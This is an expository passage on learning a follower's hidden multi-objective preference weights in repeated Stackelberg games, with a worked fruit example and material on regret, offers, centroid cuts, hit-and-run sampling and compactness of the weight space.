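# Learning a follower's hidden preference weights from its choices in repeated Stackelberg games

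## The repeated game and what the leader does not know

A Stackelberg game is a model of two players who act in turn. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and then does whatever is best for itself. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in the 1930s that a firm able to commit to a production quantity has an advantage over its rival. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) lists randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport and ranger patrols against poachers among the model's later uses.

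*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) illustrates the advantage of committing first with a small game. One player chooses up or down, and the other chooses left or right. If they move simultaneously, up is better for the first player whatever the second does, so the second plays left and the first earns 2. If the first player can commit to down beforehand, the second player's best reply is right, and the first earns 3. To gain the extra unit, the first player must predict the reply, which requires knowing what the second player wants. In the problem considered here, the leader lacks this knowledge but plays against the same follower repeatedly.

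### Apples, bananas and one round of play

In this version of the game, each player receives a payoff vector of D numbers, one for each objective. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, motivate the setting with a leader who prefers apples and a follower who prefers bananas. Each player has non-negative weights w, one per objective, that sum to 1. It ranks payoff vectors x by their utility, the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D.

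One of the games that Srisawad and colleagues simulate fits the fruit story well, with bananas as the first objective and apples as the second. The leader puts weights of 0.4 on bananas and 0.6 on apples, while the follower puts 0.8 and 0.2 on them. I'll call the leader's two actions "cautious" and "bold", and the follower's "keep" and "help".

| Leader plays | Follower plays | Leader gets (bananas, apples) | Leader's utility | Follower gets (bananas, apples) | Follower's utility |
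|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | keep | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| cautious | help | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.36 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 |
| bold | keep | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| bold | help | (2.4, 1) | 1.56 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 |

The follower's best response is its highest-utility action given what the leader did, and in this game that is always "keep". A leader with no other tool therefore plays "cautious" and earns 1. The leader would much prefer "bold" and "help", but the follower would lose 0.32 by playing "help".

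The leader can make up that loss with an offer c, a payoff vector that it gives up to the follower if the follower takes a named action. (Srisawad and colleagues call this payoff manipulation, and c its cost.) The follower gains 0.8 from each extra banana, so 0.4 bananas cover the 0.32 exactly. Giving them up lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 1.4. Covering the same loss in apples would take 1.6 apples and lower the leader's payoff by 0.96, leaving it worse off than with no offer. The leader gains from the banana offer because the two players value fruit differently, and it can't work out how much to offer without some idea of the follower's weights.

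One round runs as follows:

1. The leader picks an action and, if it wishes, attaches an offer to one of the follower's possible replies.
2. The follower sees both the action and the offer, and chooses the reply with the highest utility, counting the offer.
3. Both players receive their payoffs. The offer changes hands only if the follower took the named action.
4. The leader records the choice.

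From that record, the leader learns that the follower preferred one known payoff vector to the others available, which rules out some of the follower's possible weights.

Srisawad and colleagues study two rules for what the leader may offer. The looser rule only forbids negative amounts, as if the leader had outside resources. The stricter rule also forbids giving away more of any objective than the leader receives from the outcome. Under the stricter rule, the offer of 1.6 apples is not allowed, because "bold" and "help" bring the leader only one apple.

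### What the leader knows and what it assumes

The leader knows both payoff tables and its own weights, w^L, but not the follower's weights. At the start, it considers any non-negative weights that sum to 1 possible. This set, called the probability simplex, is its weight space. With D objectives, there are D − 1 unknowns, since the last weight follows from the rest. The fruit game has one unknown, the follower's weight on bananas.

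It is possible to know someone's payoffs but not their preferences. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a team on a quest in an online game. Every member expects the same experience points, loot and currency, and everyone knows the amounts, but how much each member cares about each reward depends on their level, class and style of play. Similarly, a contract states the price and delivery date, but how much the buyer cares about each is private.

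This is still a strong assumption, and it removes much of the difficulty. In the standard learning problem, the leader knows none of the follower's payoffs. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of observations needed then grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of actions of one player or the other. Lauffer and colleagues avoid learning a whole payoff table by assuming that the follower's utility is a hidden, fixed vector multiplied by known features of the outcome. The fruit game has the same structure, with the payoff vectors as the features and the weights as the hidden vector.

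The basic model also assumes that the follower is exact, short-sighted and constant. An exact follower always takes the action with the highest utility, so the leader can treat every choice as certain evidence about the weights. By convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which is why an offer of exactly 0.4 bananas works. A leader who distrusted this convention could offer 0.41 and lose only a further 0.004.

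A short-sighted follower considers only the current round. Letchford and colleagues say they assume this because a follower who thought ahead might mislead the leader. They suggest imagining a new follower in each round, with the same payoffs as the previous one, who has nothing to gain from building a false reputation.

The third assumption, that the weights never change, may matter most. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, studied a leader who faces a follower of a randomly drawn type each round and sees only the follower's action. They proved that for any learning method there are games, even with few actions and types, in which the leader's losses grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, the bound is on the order of 2^64. If the leader also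 observes the type after each round, it can limit the growth of its total loss to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. The bound does not carry over directly to hidden weights, because their leader starts out knowing none of the follower's payoffs, but it suggests that learning is much easier when every observation concerns the same follower.

### Regret, and why it differs from finding the weights

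The leader's score is its regret: the total utility shortfall against the best action and offer it could have chosen had it known the weights. If l*, f* and c* are the best action, reply and offer, and X^L(l, f) is the leader's payoff vector when the players choose l and f, then regret over T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [ w^L·(X^L(l*, f*) − c*) − w^L·(X^L(lₜ, fₜ) − cₜ) ],

where cₜ is zero in any round in which the leader pays nothing. In the fruit game the benchmark is 1.4 per round. A leader who never makes an offer earns 1 and adds 0.4 to its regret every round. One who plays "bold" and offers 0.5 bananas overpays slightly and adds 0.04. If it offers 0.3 bananas instead, the follower refuses, the leader is left with 0.1, and the round adds 1.3. A good method keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

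In Srisawad and colleagues' account, the leader aims to earn as much as possible over all the rounds, and learning the follower's true weights matters only so far as it helps with that. In the fruit game, suppose the leader knows only that the follower's weight on bananas is at least 0.75. Any follower with such a weight would accept an offer of 0.47 bananas, which earns the leader about 1.37 per round. Over 40 rounds, that is roughly 1.1 less than the leader could earn if it knew the exact weight. If it tried a smaller offer, a single refusal would lose it more than that, but with 4,000 rounds left the attempt would be well worth the risk.

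Sometimes the weights are not worth learning. Lauffer and colleagues note that when the leader uses only unrandomised actions, trying each one once reveals every response. In the fruit game without offers, the leader doesn't need even these trials. The follower's (1, 1) beats (0.8, 0.2) on both fruits, so every possible follower plays "keep", and the leader can play optimally in every round without learning anything about the weights. Offers make the weights worth learning, but offers often don't help the leader. When Srisawad and colleagues drew payoffs and weights at random, some offer helped the leader in only about 30–40% of games with two or three objectives, and 40–50% of games with ten.

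### Where the problem came from

The oldest line of work studies how a leader can learn what to commit to. Letchford and colleagues started it with a leader that searches for the boundaries at which the follower switches from one response to another, and Peng and colleagues developed the approach ten years later in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) learned the follower's response function rather than its utility, assuming that similar situations draw similar responses. In one of their cases, a traffic operator routes part of the traffic and watches how the remaining drivers adjust. Optimisation researchers have studied a closely related problem. In *Learning the Follower's Objective Function in Sequential Bilevel Games*, a seller must learn a buyer's utility from repeated pricing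 decisions, and the seller's results approach those it would get with full information.

Games with vector payoffs go back to David Blackwell in 1956 and to Lloyd Shapley and Fred Rigby in 1959. In the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), Rădulescu and colleagues organise much of the later work, in which each player has its own utility function over the objectives. They explain that when these functions are non-linear, it matters whether a player averages its payoffs before or after computing utility. With linear weights the order makes no difference, so the leader can add up utilities across rounds. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) introduced leaders and followers in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, but their players announce preferences to each other instead of paying for cooperation.

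A third source is preference elicitation, which studies how to learn what people want by having them compare options. Srisawad and colleagues combined the three. Economists had already studied paying a follower to change its behaviour, usually with a single quantity such as money. If there were only one objective and the payoffs were known, the leader would have no weights to learn. When there are several objectives, the leader can use the follower's response to each payment it offers to learn how the follower trades one good against another.

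### Artificial agents that learn about others

Software agents increasingly have to infer the aims of other agents. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) give advertising auctions, automated trading, self-driving and cyber-security as examples, and ask whether one agent can steer a second, which is itself learning, towards the outcome a Stackelberg leader would choose. If the first agent knows only that the second's long-run average payoff will match that of its best fixed action in hindsight, no method always succeeds, even when only two payoff tables are possible. If the first knows more about how the second learns, it can sometimes recover the second's payoffs, and a reasonably accurate estimate is enough. It then allows a margin for error, much as the fruit leader offers 0.47 bananas when 0.4 would do.

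Language models do something similar in negotiation. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), six GPT-4.1 agents bargained over a sports facility, where only 3 of 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Agents that negotiated without explicit estimates reached full agreement in 37% of runs, compared with 62% when every agent estimated the others' preferences from what they proposed and said. Better estimates did not always lead to more deals. When only the lead negotiator made estimates, a method that used proposals alone had a larger average error than asking the model directly for numerical estimates (189 against 163), but it reached full agreement more often (45% of runs against 40%).

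Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a wider gap between knowing the other side's preferences and benefiting from that knowledge. Their agents negotiated a car sale with ten contract terms, which each agent valued using private linear weights. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and their reasoning traces reflected those priorities early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had the summary, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell, because the seller used it to accommodate the buyer and asked for too little in return. The experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

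## How each choice narrows down the weights

When the follower takes an action that pays it x and passes up one that pays y, the leader learns that w·x is at least as large as w·y. Moving both terms to one side gives

w·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Only the weights are unknown. The weights that make the left side zero form a flat boundary across the weight space, which is a point for two objectives and a line for three. The follower's true weights lie on one side of this boundary or on the boundary itself, so the leader can discard all weights on the other side.

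What a choice reveals about the weights depends only on the difference between the two vectors. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) reduce every comparison to the sign of a weighted difference, so different pairs can carry the same information. A follower who picks (0.9, 0.1) over (0.5, 0.3) reveals the same thing about its weights as one who picks (0.5, 0) over (0.1, 0.2). The difference is (0.4, −0.2) in both cases, so w₁ must be at least a third.

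Each time a follower with n actions chooses one, the leader gets n − 1 comparisons, one between the chosen action and each rejected action. The leader doesn't learn how the follower ranks the rejected actions among themselves. The weights that satisfy every comparison so far make up the feasible region. This region has flat sides and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two weight vectors in the region is also in it.

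Researchers who study consumer choice narrow down weights in the same way. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), a modeller shows someone two products, keeps the part of the region consistent with the person's choice, and uses it to design the next pair. Like the basic model of the game, the method assumes that the person never chooses by mistake, since a single mistake can permanently remove the true weights from the region.

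The boundaries are flat because utility is linear. Srisawad and colleagues also simulated followers with Cobb–Douglas utility, which raises each payoff to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The logarithm of this utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, so a leader who knows the form can still use flat boundaries. In the simulations, a leader who wrongly assumed linear utility had only slightly more regret than one who used the right form.

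### A cut through a triangle

With three objectives, the weight space is a triangle. Each corner stands for a follower who cares about one objective only, and the point in the middle stands for equal weights. Suppose the follower chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.7, 0.3). The difference is (0.5, −0.5, −0.2), so

0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ − 0.2w₃ ≥ 0.

Equal weights make the left side about −0.07, so this choice rules them out. The boundary crosses the side between the first and second corners at its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the side between the first and third corners at about (0.29, 0, 0.71). The feasible region is the triangle formed by these two points and the first corner, and it covers 36% of the original area. The leader now knows that the follower cares at least as much about the first objective as about the second, though the third could still matter most to the follower.

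If the follower had also passed up a third action paying (0.2, 0.2, 0.8), the same choice would give a second cut, 0.4w₁ ≥ 0.7w₃. That would remove the part of the small triangle nearest the third corner and leave 24% of the original area.

Some comparisons remove no weights. If x is better than y in every objective, every entry of x − y is positive, so no non-negative weights can make the weighted sum negative, and the boundary does not cross the triangle. In the fruit game, "keep" and "help" are such a pair.

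A comparison is also uninformative if the leader can infer its result from earlier choices. After the choice above, the leader knows that w₁ is at least w₂, so it would learn nothing by testing whether the follower prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) state the general rule that, when learning how someone ranks a set of known items, a new comparison is informative only if its boundary passes through the region consistent with earlier answers. Their algorithm infers the answer whenever the boundary misses that region.

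### How far a game without offers can go

Without offers, the leader can observe only the choices that its payoff table allows. For example, one leader action might give the follower three replies, with payoffs (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1). The follower's utility is w₁ from the first reply, 0.6 + 0.1w₁ from the second and 1 − w₁ from the third. The follower therefore picks (0, 1) if w₁ is below 0.364, (0.7, 0.6) if w₁ is between 0.364 and 0.667, and (1, 0) if w₁ is above 0.667. If it picks (0.7, 0.6), the leader learns that w₁ lies between 0.364 and 0.667, and repeating the action would not narrow that range.

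A second leader action can narrow this range. If the replies to it give the follower payoffs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the follower's choice shows whether w₁ is above or below 0.5. Once the leader has tried every action, it has every comparison the game can produce, but it knows only which cell of the weight space contains the true weights.

In optimisation, this is called a weight set decomposition. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) defines the component of an outcome as the set of weights for which that outcome is optimal. Each leader action divides the weight space into components, one for each reply that could be best. A cell is the overlap of one component from each action. In computer science, the point location problem is to find the cell that contains an unknown point. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*,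 cite the classic result that n flat boundaries in d dimensions create at most on the order of n^d cells.

These cells can be small. If the leader has ten actions and the follower three, the follower has 30 pairs of replies to compare, and 30 lines can divide a triangle into up to 466 pieces. The leader may be unable to tell some of the pieces apart, because it sees only the follower's favourite reply, not its full ranking.

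A leader that never makes offers doesn't need to narrow down the weights any further once it knows which cell they are in, because all followers with weights in that cell have the same best response to each leader action, except for ties on the cell's edges.

### Offers create new comparisons

If the leader offers c for a reply, the follower compares that reply's payoff plus c with the payoff of its best response. The leader can choose any permitted c, so it has some control over where the next cut falls. It has less freedom than the modeller, who can invent both products, because it can only add to the payoffs of replies that already exist in the game.

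In the fruit game, the best response pays (1, 1), the alternative pays (0.8, 0.2), and the true weights are (0.8, 0.2). Suppose the leader offers c bananas and no apples for the alternative. The follower accepts if

(0.8 + c)w₁ + 0.2(1 − w₁) ≥ 1,

which simplifies to (0.6 + c)w₁ ≥ 0.8, and so to

c ≥ 0.8/w₁ − 0.6.

With w₁ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 bananas. A follower with equal weights would need 1 banana, and one with w₁ = 0.2 would need 3.4. The leader uses the formula in reverse to infer w₁ from the follower's choice. If the follower accepts c bananas, w₁ is at least 0.8/(0.6 + c), and if it refuses, w₁ is smaller than that.

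The same reasoning works for any number of objectives. Let s be the best response's payoff vector minus the alternative's, which is (0.2, 0.8) in the fruit game. If the leader compensates the follower in objective d alone, the follower needs at least (w·s)/w_d to accept the alternative. For apples, this gives (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.2 = 1.6, the figure from the start of the fruit example. The leader can also use the formula to choose where to cut the feasible region. It picks weights from the region and makes the offer that would leave a follower with those weights indifferent, so the boundary of the cut passes through them.

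A limit on offers can prevent the leader from making some cuts. Under the stricter rule, a leader who plays "bold" and wants "help" can give at most 2.4 bananas or 1 apple. It can test any value of w₁ from about 0.27 to 1 by offering only bananas, and any value from 0 to 0.5 by offering only apples. In this game the two ranges overlap, so the leader can still test every possible weight.

Srisawad and colleagues call an offer informative if it makes the named action better than the best response in at least one objective and worse in at least one other. Any offer of more than 0.2 bananas and no apples is informative, because the follower would end up with more than 1 banana but only 0.2 apples. If the offer is less than 0.2 bananas and no apples, "help" is worse on both fruits, so every possible follower refuses.

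The safe offer, at the other extreme, is 0.2 bananas and 0.8 apples, which raises "help" to exactly (1, 1). Every possible follower accepts it, because ties are assumed to go the leader's way, so the leader learns nothing. The offer also lowers the leader's payoff from "bold" and "help" by 0.56, from 1.56 to 1. The leader could get the same payoff by playing "cautious" and offering nothing.

The definition of an informative offer uses only the payoff tables, so such an offer is guaranteed to give the leader new information only in the first round. For example, an offer of 1 banana is informative in the first round and still fits the definition after the follower has accepted 0.47 bananas, but by then the leader already knows the follower will accept it. In later rounds, an offer gives the leader new information only if its boundary also crosses the current feasible region, as in Jamieson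 and Nowak's rule.

### A binary search for the banana weight

With two objectives, the feasible region is an interval of possible values for w₁. The leader can halve it each round by making the offer that a follower at the midpoint would be indifferent to. In the fruit game, the search begins like this:

| Round | Midpoint | Offer (bananas) | Follower | Interval for w₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
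| 1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | accepts | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.467 | accepts | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.314 | refuses | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.385 | refuses | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

After four answers, the interval for the weight is a sixteenth of its original length, and the leader knows the follower's threshold lies between 0.385 and 0.467 bananas. A fifth offer of 0.424 bananas would succeed and raise the lower end of the weight interval to about 0.781.

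Halving the range of weights isn't the same as halving the range of offers. After the first round, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 banana. The midpoint is 0.6, but the leader offers 0.467. An offer of 0.6 would have tested whether w₁ is above 0.667. A leader who cares mainly about the size of the payment might prefer to search over offers directly.

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) uses this search in a setting where a principal pays an agent in a single currency and doesn't know how much payment each action requires. The principal runs a separate binary search for each action. Each search takes log₂T of the T rounds, rounded up. Afterwards, the principal pays its upper estimate plus 1/T to make sure the agent accepts. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the searches take 100 rounds in total.

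A leader who is learning weights can do better than this, because it can use the follower's answer about one action to learn about the others. In the fruit game, the follower's payoffs are the same whether the leader plays "cautious" or "bold", so an offer that works with one will work with the other.

### Choosing one estimate from the region

With three or more objectives, the region has no midpoint in the ordinary sense, so the leader needs another way to choose which weights to cut through. Srisawad and colleagues try picking weights at random from the feasible region, and they also try using the region's centroid, which is the average of all the weights in it.

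A random pick may land near the edge of the region, and then the more likely answer removes very little of it. With two objectives, if the true weight is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a random cut leaves two-thirds of it on average, while a midpoint cut always leaves half. In the simulations, leaders who used the centroid had less regret than those who picked at random.

Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least a fixed share of the volume on each side. *Centroids and equilibrium points of convex bodies* (2024) gives (1 + 1/d)^d − 1 as the exact upper limit on the ratio of the larger piece to the smaller in d dimensions, so the smaller piece holds at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the total. Since D objectives leave D − 1 unknowns, the minimum share is half with two objectives, 4/9 with three and 27/64 with four. It never falls below 1/e,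 or about 37%. The leader removes at least the minimum share whatever the follower answers. With three objectives, ten such cuts leave at most 0.3% of the triangle.

The earlier three-objective example illustrates the guarantee. After the follower chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), the centroid of the remaining triangle is about (0.60, 0.17, 0.24). A follower with those weights would need an extra 0.28 units of the first objective to switch to the action it rejected. If the leader offers this amount, 55% of the region remains after an acceptance and 45% after a refusal. The first choice split the original triangle less evenly, leaving 36% of it, while the opposite choice would have left 64%.

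Computing a centroid exactly is very hard when there are many objectives. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, point out that an approximation is enough and takes a manageable amount of computation. Srisawad and colleagues approximate it by averaging a sample of weights, which they draw by a method called hit-and-run:

1. Start from any weights in the feasible region.
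2. Choose a random direction and find the stretch of that line that lies inside the region.
3. Jump to a random point on the stretch, and repeat from there.

In the long run, the sampled points cover the region evenly, but successive points lie close together, so the leader should keep only some of them. Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2013), in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis*, found that keeping one point in every (D − 1)³, where D is the number of objectives, gives a uniform sample. The leader would keep one point in 8 with three objectives and one in 729 with ten. In an example from *Package ‘hitandrun’* (van Valkenhoef and Tervonen, 2022), where the first of three weights is at least as large as each of the others, the program takes 8,000 steps to produce 1,000 weight vectors.

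A small region can still give a poor estimate, because a region can lose most of its volume and remain long and thin. Suppose the leader has established that w₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.51 but knows nothing about how the follower divides the rest between the second and third objectives. The region covers only 1% of the triangle. To make up for the follower losing 0.1 units of the first objective, giving back 0.1 units of the same objective would certainly be enough. In the second objective, the leader would need to give about 0.1 units if w₂ is 0.5 and about 1 unit if w₂ is 0.05. Finding out whether w₁ is above 0.505 would halve the region again without helping the leader choose between these amounts.

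Lobel and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they studied a seller who prices products with many features and sees only whether each one sells. They proved that always cutting through the centroid can perform much worse than the best method when someone else chooses the products. Their own algorithm tracks the directions in which the region is already narrow and concentrates on the rest. The leader is in a better position than the seller because it can influence the direction of the cut by choosing which reply to reward and in which objective.

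*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a cutting method for learning linear weights from comparisons and a slower but more reliable "sieving" method that provably converges to the true utility function. In experiments, a combination of the two outperformed either method alone.

### Predicting replies and acceptance

Even before the leader has an accurate estimate of the weights, it can use the feasible region to predict the follower's best response to an action it has never tried. Srisawad and colleagues treat all the weights in the region as equally likely, so the probability that a response is the best one is the share of the region in which it gives the follower the highest utility. The leader predicts the response with the largest share. It therefore doesn't have to try every action, including those likely to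 give it a low payoff.

In the earlier example, the follower's replies to the action pay (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1). If the leader knows nothing about w₁, the three replies are best in 33%, 30% and 36% of the interval, so the leader predicts (0, 1), although this is more likely to be wrong than right. If it instead used the best response at the centroid, w₁ = 0.5, it would predict (0.7, 0.6), the least likely of the three. If the leader then learns from another action that w₁ is at least 0.5, the shares become 67%, 33% and zero, and both methods predict (1, 0).

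Decision analysts have used the same calculation since the late 1990s, under the name Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes a version in which an analyst samples many possible weights and counts how often each option comes first. The analyst also averages the weights that put a given option first, to show what sort of person would choose it. In the game, the options are the follower's possible replies, and the average for each reply is the centroid of the region that would remain if the follower chose it. Before playing an action, the leader can therefore work out what its estimate would be after each possible reply.

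The method also shows which predictions are uncertain. In *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024), a dean compares five students using 100,000 sampled weight vectors. In one set of results, one student does at least as well as two of the others under every sampled vector, but at least as well as the remaining two under only 51% of the vectors. A leader whose prediction is that close should expect to be wrong about half the time.

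A leader's wrong prediction can persist if the follower's choices never contradict it. In some of Srisawad and colleagues' simulated games, no offer could benefit the leader, but a leader who considered only the current round's expected utility mistook another reply for the follower's best response. The leader then paid the follower to take an action the follower would have taken anyway. The follower accepted each time, as the leader expected, so the leader never discovered the mistake and kept paying.

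The probability that the follower accepts an offer is likewise the share of the region in which accepting is at least as good as refusing. After the four rounds of binary search in the fruit game, w₁ lies between 0.75 and 0.8125. The probability of acceptance is 20% for an offer of 0.40 bananas, 45% for 0.42 and 81% for 0.45. These probabilities describe the leader's uncertainty, as the follower would accept all three offers.

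The follower's choices determine the cuts, but the probabilities also depend on treating all the remaining weights as equally likely. Srisawad and colleagues do this because they assume no prior information. A leader could just as reasonably treat all the remaining thresholds as equally likely. After the first round of the search, when w₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, an offer of 0.40 bananas has a 40% chance if the weights are equally likely and a 25% chance if the thresholds are. After the fourth round, the two figures are 20% and 19%, so the assumption matters most in the early rounds.

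Computing these shares for every possible offer takes a lot of time when there are many objectives and actions. Srisawad and colleagues save time by considering only offers that would leave a follower with the chosen weights indifferent, and by assuming that each has a 50% chance of acceptance. The 50% figure is exact for a cut through the midpoint of an interval. For a cut through the centroid, the true share, by Grünbaum's result, is between 37% and 63%. If the leader picks the weights at random, the share could be almost anything, so 50% may be a poor guess.

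## What a compact weight space contributes

Srisawad and colleagues assume that the follower's weights come from a compact set. For lists of numbers such as weights, compact means closed and bounded. A bounded set fits inside some finite box. A closed set contains its edges, so a sequence of points in the set can't approach a limit outside it. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is compact. Without the 1, it is bounded but not closed. The set of all numbers from 0 upwards is closed but not bounded.

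The simplex is compact, which guarantees that the leader's estimates and probabilities exist, but the leader can learn where the follower's weights lie in the simplex only from the follower's choices. The simplex is also convex and contains no negative weights, and these properties help the leader independently of compactness.

### Why the weights sum to 1

The follower's choices cannot reveal the scale of its weights. A follower with weights of 8 and 2 makes the same choices as one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every utility by that number and leaves their order unchanged. Raw weights therefore form an unbounded cone of rays from the origin, which with two objectives is the quarter of the plane where neither weight is negative. The leader can hope to learn only which ray the follower's weights lie on.

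The simplex keeps one point from each ray. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) uses this fact when inferring a decision-maker's objective from repeated observations of one decision. The simplex also excludes the origin, where every weight is zero. A follower with zero weights would be indifferent between all outcomes, so those weights would fit any record of choices. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) instead excludes this trivial answer by requiring the weight vector to have length 1.

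The leader can ignore the scale of the weights because scaling them multiplies the top and bottom of the payment formula, (w·s)/w_d, by the same factor. Weights of 8 and 2 therefore give the same 0.4 bananas as before.

### What the leader gets from a closed and bounded set

Because the simplex is bounded, the leader can treat all weights as equally likely at the start. It couldn't do this with raw weights, which have no upper limit. If every value of the banana weight from 0 upwards were equally likely, each interval of length 1 would have the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

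The meaning of "equally likely" still depends on how the leader normalizes the weights. If the two weights sum to 1 and are uniformly distributed, the banana weight has a 20% chance of being at least 0.8. If the leader instead uses vectors of length 1 and treats all directions between the two axes as equally likely, the chance of drawing one of those same followers is about 16%.

A bounded set also has a finite size, so the leader can measure its progress by how much of the set remains. When the follower accepts 1 banana in the fruit game, half of the interval for w₁ remains, whereas the matching set of raw weights has infinite area before and after the choice. Finite size also makes it possible to count the small regions needed to cover the weight space, and so to bound the number of comparisons needed.

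If the set is closed as well as bounded, a best-fitting estimate exists even when no weights fit every choice, because a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its minimum. Suppose an imperfect follower accepts 0.3 bananas in one round and refuses 0.5 in another. The first choice requires w₁ to be at least 0.889, and the second requires it to be at most 0.727. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each choice is a mistake that loses the follower 0.08 in utility, and any other point in the simplex makes one mistake larger. Without the rule that weights sum to 1, the leader could shrink both mistakes to 0.008 by using weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and could keep shrinking them until all the weights were zero, which is a meaningless answer.

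A measure of fit based on the distance between predicted and observed replies can jump, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the predicted reply. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, found that their measure is lower semicontinuous, which is weaker than continuity and means roughly that the measure takes the lower value wherever it jumps. This is enough for a minimum to exist on a compact set. The measure has this property because, when several replies tie for best, they count the one closest to the observed reply.

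### Ties and missing boundaries

In Srisawad and colleagues' definition of the feasible region, an acceptance means the offer was at least as good as the best response, while a refusal means it was strictly worse. Each refusal therefore excludes part of the region's boundary, so the region is no longer closed, even though the simplex is.

In the third round of the binary search, for example, the follower refused 0.314 bananas, so w₁ had to be below 0.875. Estimates of 0.87, 0.874 and 0.8749 all fit that refusal, but their limit, 0.875, does not, because a follower with that weight would have been indifferent and by convention would have accepted.

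The simplest remedy is to count ties as consistent with either answer, so that a refusal means w₁ is at most 0.875. The region is then closed, so the limit of consistent estimates is also consistent. The change adds only a boundary, which has no length or area, so it doesn't alter the centroid or the probability of any reply as long as the region has some size. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also let neighbouring best-response regions share a boundary, although their regions contain the leader's randomised strategies rather than the follower's weights.

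Counting ties also protects the leader if the follower doesn't break them as expected. In Ge and colleagues' model, an indifferent person picks either option with equal probability. Suppose such a follower has equal weights, and the leader's offer of 1 banana leaves the follower indifferent. If the follower refuses, a leader who treats the refusal as a strict preference concludes that w₁ is below 0.5 and permanently discards the true value, while a leader who allows for ties keeps 0.5 at the edge of the region.

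A leader that allows for ties still doesn't know what an indifferent follower will do next. Bacchiocchi and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm for assuming that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. When their own algorithm has to check a corner of a region, it instead tests a point slightly inside, close enough that any best response there is also a best response at the corner. The leader in the fruit example takes the same precaution when it offers 0.41 bananas instead of 0.4.

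### Weights that no comparison separates

A compact region can stay large no matter how many choices the leader observes. Ge and colleagues prove this for the simplex by considering comparisons in which one option is always better in every objective. Every possible person then gives the same answers, as in the fruit game without offers. If one person cares only about the first objective and another only about the second, their weights are √2 apart, so any estimate must be at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them.

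Repeated observations under the same constraints don't narrow down the objective either. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a patient who records what they eat every day for months while facing the same dietary constraints. Averaging the noisy records gives an increasingly accurate estimate of the intended diet. But the set of objectives that would make that diet optimal depends only on the diet, so it is the same after one perfect observation as after thousands. The set is compact and usually infinite.

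Recovering the true weights requires a separate condition, identifiability. In Aswani and colleagues' version, every wrong set of parameters must lead to different decisions from the true set in situations that occur with positive probability. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) points out that this often fails when the available options never change. If the options always form the same square, for instance, many different objectives select the same corner. Unlike a passive observer, the leader in a game with offers can change the options, so it has a way to meet the condition.

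### When the payment has no upper limit

All the weights in the simplex lie between 0 and 1, but the payments they imply can be arbitrarily large. The payment in objective d is calculated by dividing by w_d, so it grows without limit as w_d approaches zero if the follower still loses something in the objectives it does care about.

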